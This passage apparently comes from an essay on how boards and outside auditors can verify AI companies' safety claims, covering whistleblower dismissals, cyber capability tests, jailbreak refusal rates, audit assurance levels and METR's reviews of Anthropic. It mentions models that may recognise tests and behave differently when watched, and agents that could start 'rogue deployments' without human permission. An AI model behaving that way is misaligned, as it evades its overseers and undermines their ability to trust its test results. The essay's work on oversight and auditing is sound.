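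Wang's case seems different. She said she accidentally opened an executive's email, which she could still see because of an IT error, and reported it within minutes. Her account appears in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by Koch and two other critics of OpenAI. They argue that the company promised to share information with evaluators and then dismissed people for allegedly doing so. Less than three weeks earlier, Altman had called giving independent evaluators employee-like access "a great idea".

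Both sides could be partly right, because someone whose job is to brief an evaluator can still send it something the company had good reason to withhold. To settle the matter, an investigator would need the messages, the written limits on what each researcher could share, and a record of how OpenAI treated other employees who broke the same rules. METR should have its own copies of any messages Korbak sent it, so OpenAI does not control all the evidence. OpenAI's safety committee could ask METR for those copies.

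SB 53 might not help the researchers even if their account is correct, because METR is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI. They would have a stronger claim if they had also raised a protected concern with a manager and could show that doing so contributed to their dismissal.

Two earlier dismissals raised the same difficulty. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner says the company reprimanded him for sending the board a memo about weak security and later dismissed him. OpenAI said it dismissed him for leaking, but Aschenbrenner says the material contained nothing confidential. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI dismissed a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee,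 which she denies.

A company that retaliates against a critic will usually give some other reason, so colleagues cannot tell retaliation from a dismissal for real misconduct. In either case, they may keep quiet for fear of being punished themselves. OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing the rules on what its staff may tell evaluators, with examples, so that employees know the limits before they speak.

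### How much a tip is worth

Employees can be honestly mistaken. For example, a tester who reports that the safeguards failed in April may not know that engineers fixed them in May. An employee may also want a rival's job or be about to join a competitor. Several reports can come from a single source, as with Sutskever's memo, which relied heavily on Murati. Even so, a tip can be strong evidence. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an employee will speak up if the chief executive is hiding a test result, and a 2% chance that someone will mistakenly report a cover-up when there is none. A director who initially thinks there is a 30% chance of a cover-up should raise that estimate to 81% after a tip, but lower it only to 26% without one.

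If fear of dismissal halved both chances, a tip would still raise the suspicion to 81%, but silence would lower it only to 28%. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a lack of hotline tips should not reassure a board much, especially when employees are afraid to report.

A director should use the tip to decide which records to request. If only four people read the April report, asking for it by name could expose whoever mentioned it. The director could instead ask for every test report since March, which would include the April one. The records would also show whether the informant was mistaken, whatever their motive. Requesting records this way keeps details of the flaw inside the company, whereas a leak to the press might help attackers.

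Employees who own shares in the company can have a financial reason to stay silent even without a restrictive exit agreement. An employee with $2 million in shares would lose $200,000 if a safety scandal cut the company's value by a tenth, and a ban on retaliation would not make up that loss. One former OpenAI employee quoted in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* sold all their shares to avoid a conflict of interest with METR's work. A board could reduce the same conflict by paying its senior testers in cash instead of shares.

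## What outside verification of safety claims can establish

An employee's tip can help a director identify which claim to doubt, but someone still has to verify the claim, which means checking it against evidence that the person making it does not control. How much an outsider can establish depends on what the claim is about.

| Kind of claim | Evidence needed | Access required | What would remain unknown |
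|---|---|---|---|
| What a model can do ("It cannot break into a well-defended network") | Tests that outsiders design and run | The model, with its safeguards switched off | Whether more time, better tools or different instructions would have got more out of it |
| How well safeguards work ("It refuses requests for help with hacking") | Outsiders' attempts to get past them | The version customers use, and details of the company's own tests | Attacks that nobody tried, and the effect of later changes |
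| Whether staff followed a process ("The safety panel approved the release") | Dated minutes, checklists and computer logs | Internal records and interviews | How carefully the panel worked, and anything nobody wrote down |
| What the company spent ("A fifth of our computing power goes to safety research") | Allocation decisions and records of computer use | Records for the whole company, not only the safety team | Whether the research was any use |
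| What the company intends ("We would hold back a dangerous model") | Plans, messages and decisions in similar cases | Board papers and executives' correspondence | What the company will do when keeping its word is expensive |

Intentions are the hardest to check, because no record can show what a company will do next year. Leaders can make an intention easier to check by naming a specific action, whereas nobody can check a promise only to take safety seriously. In a September 2026 essay quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access". A month later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give such access to a team from METR, the nonprofit evaluator, and METR knows whether the announcement is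 true.

### Testing what a model can do

OpenAI has rated both GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, "critical" for cyberattacks. Under OpenAI's definition, a model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

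The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Unlike AISI's earlier test networks, it contained no deliberate weak route for models to find. AISI (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra both broke in on every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, at a median cost of $168, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times out of 11, at $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

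Twelve successes are much stronger evidence that a model can do something than twelve failures would have been that it can't. A model that succeeds on one attempt in five has about a 7% chance of failing 12 times in a row, and an attacker paying $168 per attempt could afford to keep trying. AISI noted that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. This is awkward for boards because reassuring claims are usually about what a model cannot do.

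AISI said its results supported OpenAI's rating. The results are relevant to the part of the definition about new attacks on hardened targets, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes some limits. Zero Energy had automated defences but no security staff watching for intruders, so the tests can't show whether the models would go unnoticed in a real company. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold.

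Another outside test covered the part of the definition about flaws in real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a 39% success rate on its "Hard" challenges, which use real software and hardware, but no success on any "Elite" challenge. A reader who saw only one of these two tests could form a very different view of the model than a reader who saw only the other.

### Testing safeguards

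AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so its results don't show how well those safeguards protect the public. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its own jailbreak tests, which use requests meant to trick a model into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

This is a good claim to check because it gives a number for a named model. An outsider could run the same requests, then write new ones to test whether the figure holds for attacks that OpenAI did not choose. The practical risk depends on how many times an attacker tries. If each request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who made 20 requests would have an 83% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI monitors accounts for misuse, so the true risk could be higher or lower.

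Models may behave differently during tests, as Volkswagen's cars did, so an executive can sincerely report a good result and still be wrong.

### Checking that a safety panel approved a release

Suppose a chief executive tells the directors that the company's safety panel has approved a model. They could ask the head of the panel, but people can give conflicting accounts of an approval, as Murati's testimony about a disputed safety review showed. An outside reviewer would do better to ask for three sets of records:

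- The panel's own minutes, with the date, the people present, the exact version of the model and any conditions.
- The test results that the panel saw, along with the testers' full logs. A comparison would reveal whether someone had dropped an alarming result before the meeting.
- Computer logs that show when anyone outside the company first used that version. If this happened before the approval, the company released the model too early.

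The version matters because a company may keep changing a model after the panel has seen it. The chief executive's statement could then be true of a model that no customer uses. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, suggests that auditors develop statistical signatures of a model's behaviour to confirm that the model they examined is the one in use.

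The minutes would not show whether the panel had done its job well. A panel that approved a model in five minutes could leave the same one-line record as a panel that argued for a day, so the reviewer would also need to interview its members. Missing minutes would not prove that the panel never approved the model, though they would look suspicious at a company that normally keeps them.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

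In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then for alignment research over the next four years. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team, called Superalignment. In May 2024, both resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team had never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Quartz.

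Whether OpenAI was breaking its promise depends on what the promise meant. One of Fortune's sources said the team never learned how the company would calculate the 20%, and gave several possible readings. Suppose OpenAI had secured enough computing power by July 2023 to supply 1,000 units a year. The table shows how much the team should have received after ten months if OpenAI supplied the team's share evenly within each year.

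| Reading of the promise | Units due by May 2024 |
|---|---|
| 20% each year for four years | 167 |
| 5% each year for four years | 42 |
| 1% in each of the first three years, and the bulk in the fourth | 8 |

A team that had received 10 units would have been far behind under the first reading and slightly ahead under the last. The four years do not end until July 2027, so under the last reading OpenAI could still keep the promise through other teams, if their research counts.

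The following records would settle the matter:

1. Contracts and inventories from July 2023, to establish how much computing power OpenAI had secured.
2. Drafts of the announcement and messages about it, to establish what its leaders meant by 20% and which work they meant to include.
3. The quarterly decisions that divided computing power between teams, and any requests from the Superalignment team that managers refused.
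4. Logs of which projects used which chips, and for how long.
5. The same logs for alignment research elsewhere in the company, before and after the team closed.

OpenAI holds nearly all of these. A cloud provider's invoices could independently confirm the total amount of computing, but probably not what OpenAI used it for. To check that, an auditor would have to sample the logs and ask researchers whether projects labelled as alignment were about something else. Brundage and colleagues call this accounting technically challenging, and expect that less thorough audits would have to take a company's word for how it uses its computers.

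Even a clear breach in the logs would not prove that OpenAI's leaders lied in 2023, because they may have meant to keep the promise and then given the chips to products when demand grew. To show deception, an investigator would need evidence from around the time of the announcement, such as a budget that left no room for the 20%. Deception would be easier to show if an executive had later told the board that the promise was on schedule, because the directors could compare that statement with the allocations up to that date.

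### What METR found inside Anthropic

Anthropic publishes reports on the risk of its models contributing to a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed several of them using nonpublic material. For its first review, METR (2025) read redacted and unredacted drafts, obtained more evidence in writing and in conversation, and found the redactions justified on balance.

METR's next review concerned the risk that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 would take harmful actions on its own. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* reports that METR received the full text of Anthropic's report, a draft of Anthropic's internal critique and answers to more than two dozen questions. The public version had five redactions. METR thought that publishing those passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without helping the public much, apart from some information in one of them.

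METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting arguments weak. It thought Opus 4.6 might have recognised some of Anthropic's tests, and it knew of minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. METR (2026) also said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Directors deciding whether to release a model do not have that evidence.

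A review published in May 2026 was more critical. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey's most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%. All 16 employees could have chosen that answer while thinking the chance was 40%, so their answers could not establish that it was "very low".

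METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* also points out that the survey's title and wording might have nudged employees towards answers that made the model look less capable. METR (2026) judged the evidence in Anthropic's report "inadequate to establish" its conclusion, and accepted the conclusion only because of other evidence, such as METR's own tests. A board that had read only Anthropic's conclusion would have been right about the risk, but without good evidence for its view.

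Outside reviewers can also examine models that a company has not released. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the models' unedited reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concludes that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It also concludes that the agents could not have made these deployments very hard to shut down.

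### The proposal for frontier AI audits

METR's work comes closer to an audit than most outside testing does. Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field at the end of 2025 and found that most evaluators had only the access an ordinary customer has, and that few looked at how companies made decisions. In January 2026 they published a proposal for auditors to verify a company's safety and security claims and compare its practices with relevant standards, using confidential records as well as tests.

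They define four levels of assurance, which differ in how much the auditor must take on trust.

| Level | Length and access | What it could catch | What it could miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one system, some internal information | Obvious dangerous abilities; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
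| 2, moderate | Months; internal safety documents, samples of logs, records of computing power, staff interviews | Carelessness; favourable results picked from a larger set | Long-running concealment; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; any system, process or decision | Most concealment; material misrepresentation | Sophisticated deception, such as collusion or tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
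| 4, very high | Continuous; surprise inspections, several independent teams, logs that reveal tampering | Deliberate deception, including small secret training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for the most capable AI systems and level 2 as an early goal for the leading companies. They count METR's first review of Anthropic among the first level 1 audits. They thought level 2 would become practical in 2026, but level 3 would be possible no earlier than early 2027 and level 4 no earlier than late 2027.

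Audits at levels 1 and 2 can find mistakes but are less likely to find fraud, which seriously limits their use to a board that suspects its chief executive of deceiving it. At level 2, the auditors still assume that the company is not deceiving them and that the records they sampled are typical. They might confirm that the safety panel approved one release without learning that a more dangerous model was running elsewhere in the company. Level 3 is the lowest level at which auditors try to catch an executive who hides evidence.

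A board could adopt some of the proposal's precautions at once. Auditors can choose at random which logs to read and compare what the company published with its private records. If the company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion instead of leaving the question open. An executive would then gain much less by withholding a bad result.

A level 2 audit costs about as much as the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53, but that amount is small compared with the harm a false safety claim could do.

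### Who chooses the reviewer

Companies usually decide which evaluators to admit and what they may examine, and sometimes pay the evaluators. SE Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few staff, it lacks independence, and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

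METR has been frank about how this dependence affects its work. In the study of four companies, any participant could withdraw without METR disclosing it, so readers could not tell whether a fifth company had joined and then left. METR also says that its need for good relations with the companies influenced how hard it pushed back on redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither easy to defend nor very relevant to its main conclusions.

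The usual remedies concern money. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate, and Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the company to pay for evaluations at the higher levels. A government body like AISI, which has studied more than 30 advanced systems according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, does not need a company's fees. But an evaluator that takes no payment may still soften its findings to secure future access.

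The objection counts more against favourable reviews than critical ones, because a reviewer who wants to stay welcome has a reason to omit criticism but no reason to invent it. METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate even though Anthropic could have vetoed the review, which makes the criticism more believable. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic also had a veto over that review but redacted nothing. If a company can veto reviews, readers cannot know how many critical ones it has blocked, so a favourable one is weak evidence.

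Overseers can avoid much of this by commissioning the review themselves. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not done so when it came out. The trustees or directors could choose the reviewer, set the questions and sign a contract that the chief executive cannot cancel.

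### Late results, secrets and missing standards

Outside findings often arrive after the decision they could have influenced. Anthropic's August report covered its models as of 15 July. METR published its review of the report's section on automated research on 5 November, 113 days after that cutoff. METR's earlier review of the same subject did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had developed in the meantime.

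This delay can be avoided. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, just before OpenAI released it, although the results were not made public until 1 December. A board could insist on seeing such results before it approves a launch, even if they are published later. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that an auditor's approval should lapse automatically when the company makes an important change to the model or its safeguards. Late reviews can still help in judging candour, because they can show whether an executive's statement was true when it was made.

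Secrecy is harder to overcome. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and is based on unusually deep access. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. The assessment says that METR could still share its main conclusions about risk freely, and it describes which important evidence is missing. Readers can therefore see how much they are taking on trust, but they cannot check METR's reasoning themselves.

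Redactions affect the public much more than directors, who can read the full version. The reviewer's contract should state that directors have this access, because a chief executive who controls the redactions could otherwise send the board the same edited copy the public gets.

Reviewers also lack agreed standards for what counts as safe enough. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low. But METR thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold, and the evidence was open to more than one interpretation. There is no accepted way to measure whether a model has crossed such a threshold, so honest experts could disagree about the same records, and an auditor cannot treat their disagreement as proof that the company misreported anything.

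An auditor can check some claims without an industry standard, such as whether the safety panel met on the date in its minutes or whether a company summarised its own survey correctly. A board can start with claims like these while experts work out how to measure the rest.

### What a failed check proves

A safety claim that Anthropic published from its survey failed a check by METR. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the company's threshold for automating research. Five of the 16 had initially given an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had changed their minds. But one of the five never directly answered the question, so METR judged Anthropic's statement "not accurate" and said the company should have reported 15 answers below 50% and one missing.

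METR showed the statement was wrong, but not that anyone had lied. Anthropic thought the fifth employee "was clearly answering something different", so whoever wrote the summary may have sincerely counted that person as a no. Anthropic also told METR about the missing answer, which someone trying to hide it would have been unlikely to do. Showing deception would take a different kind of evidence, such as a message in which the writer admitted the summary was wrong and decided to keep it.

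Directors can learn more from several failed checks than from one. If honest mistakes were equally likely to make a company look safer or less safe, the chance that five in a row would make it look safer would be about 3%. That pattern could still be innocent, because people who believe in their product tend to look harder for errors in bad results than in good ones. Either way, the directors would have grounds to stop relying on the executive's summaries.

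Proof becomes easier when executives put their claims in writing, with dates and details. The table gives invented examples.

| Vague claim | Claim that someone can check |
|---|---|
| "Our safeguards are strong." | "On 3 March, version 4.2 refused 915 of the 1,000 requests in our hacking test. The head of testing sent me the results that day." |
| "Safety signed off on it." | "The safety panel approved version 4.2 on 10 March, with one member against, after seeing the full biology and hacking results." |
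| "We are giving safety a fifth of our computing power." | "Alignment research will receive 50 million chip-hours by 30 June. This excludes work on products, and the board will see the total every quarter." |

If a claim is detailed, an investigator can compare its wording with the test log and its date with the executive's emails. A note about who supplied the results is especially useful because it shows where the executive's belief came from. It also protects an honest chief executive whose head of testing sent the wrong file.

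Detailed claims should also deter some false statements, because an executive who expects someone to check them against the log has more to fear from making them up. They should prevent some honest mistakes as well, because the executive has to look up the version and date before signing. But executives may respond by claiming less. A director can address this by asking for particular facts before a vote and treating any missing answer as a reason to delay it.

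A detailed statement can still mislead by leaving something out. The directors could therefore ask the chief executive to add, on the day of the vote, "I know of no later result that casts doubt on this." In the earlier example, the chief executive read the testers' April report and did not mention it in May. If the signed statement had included that sentence, it would have been false, and the emailed reply to the testers would help to prove that the chief executive knew it.
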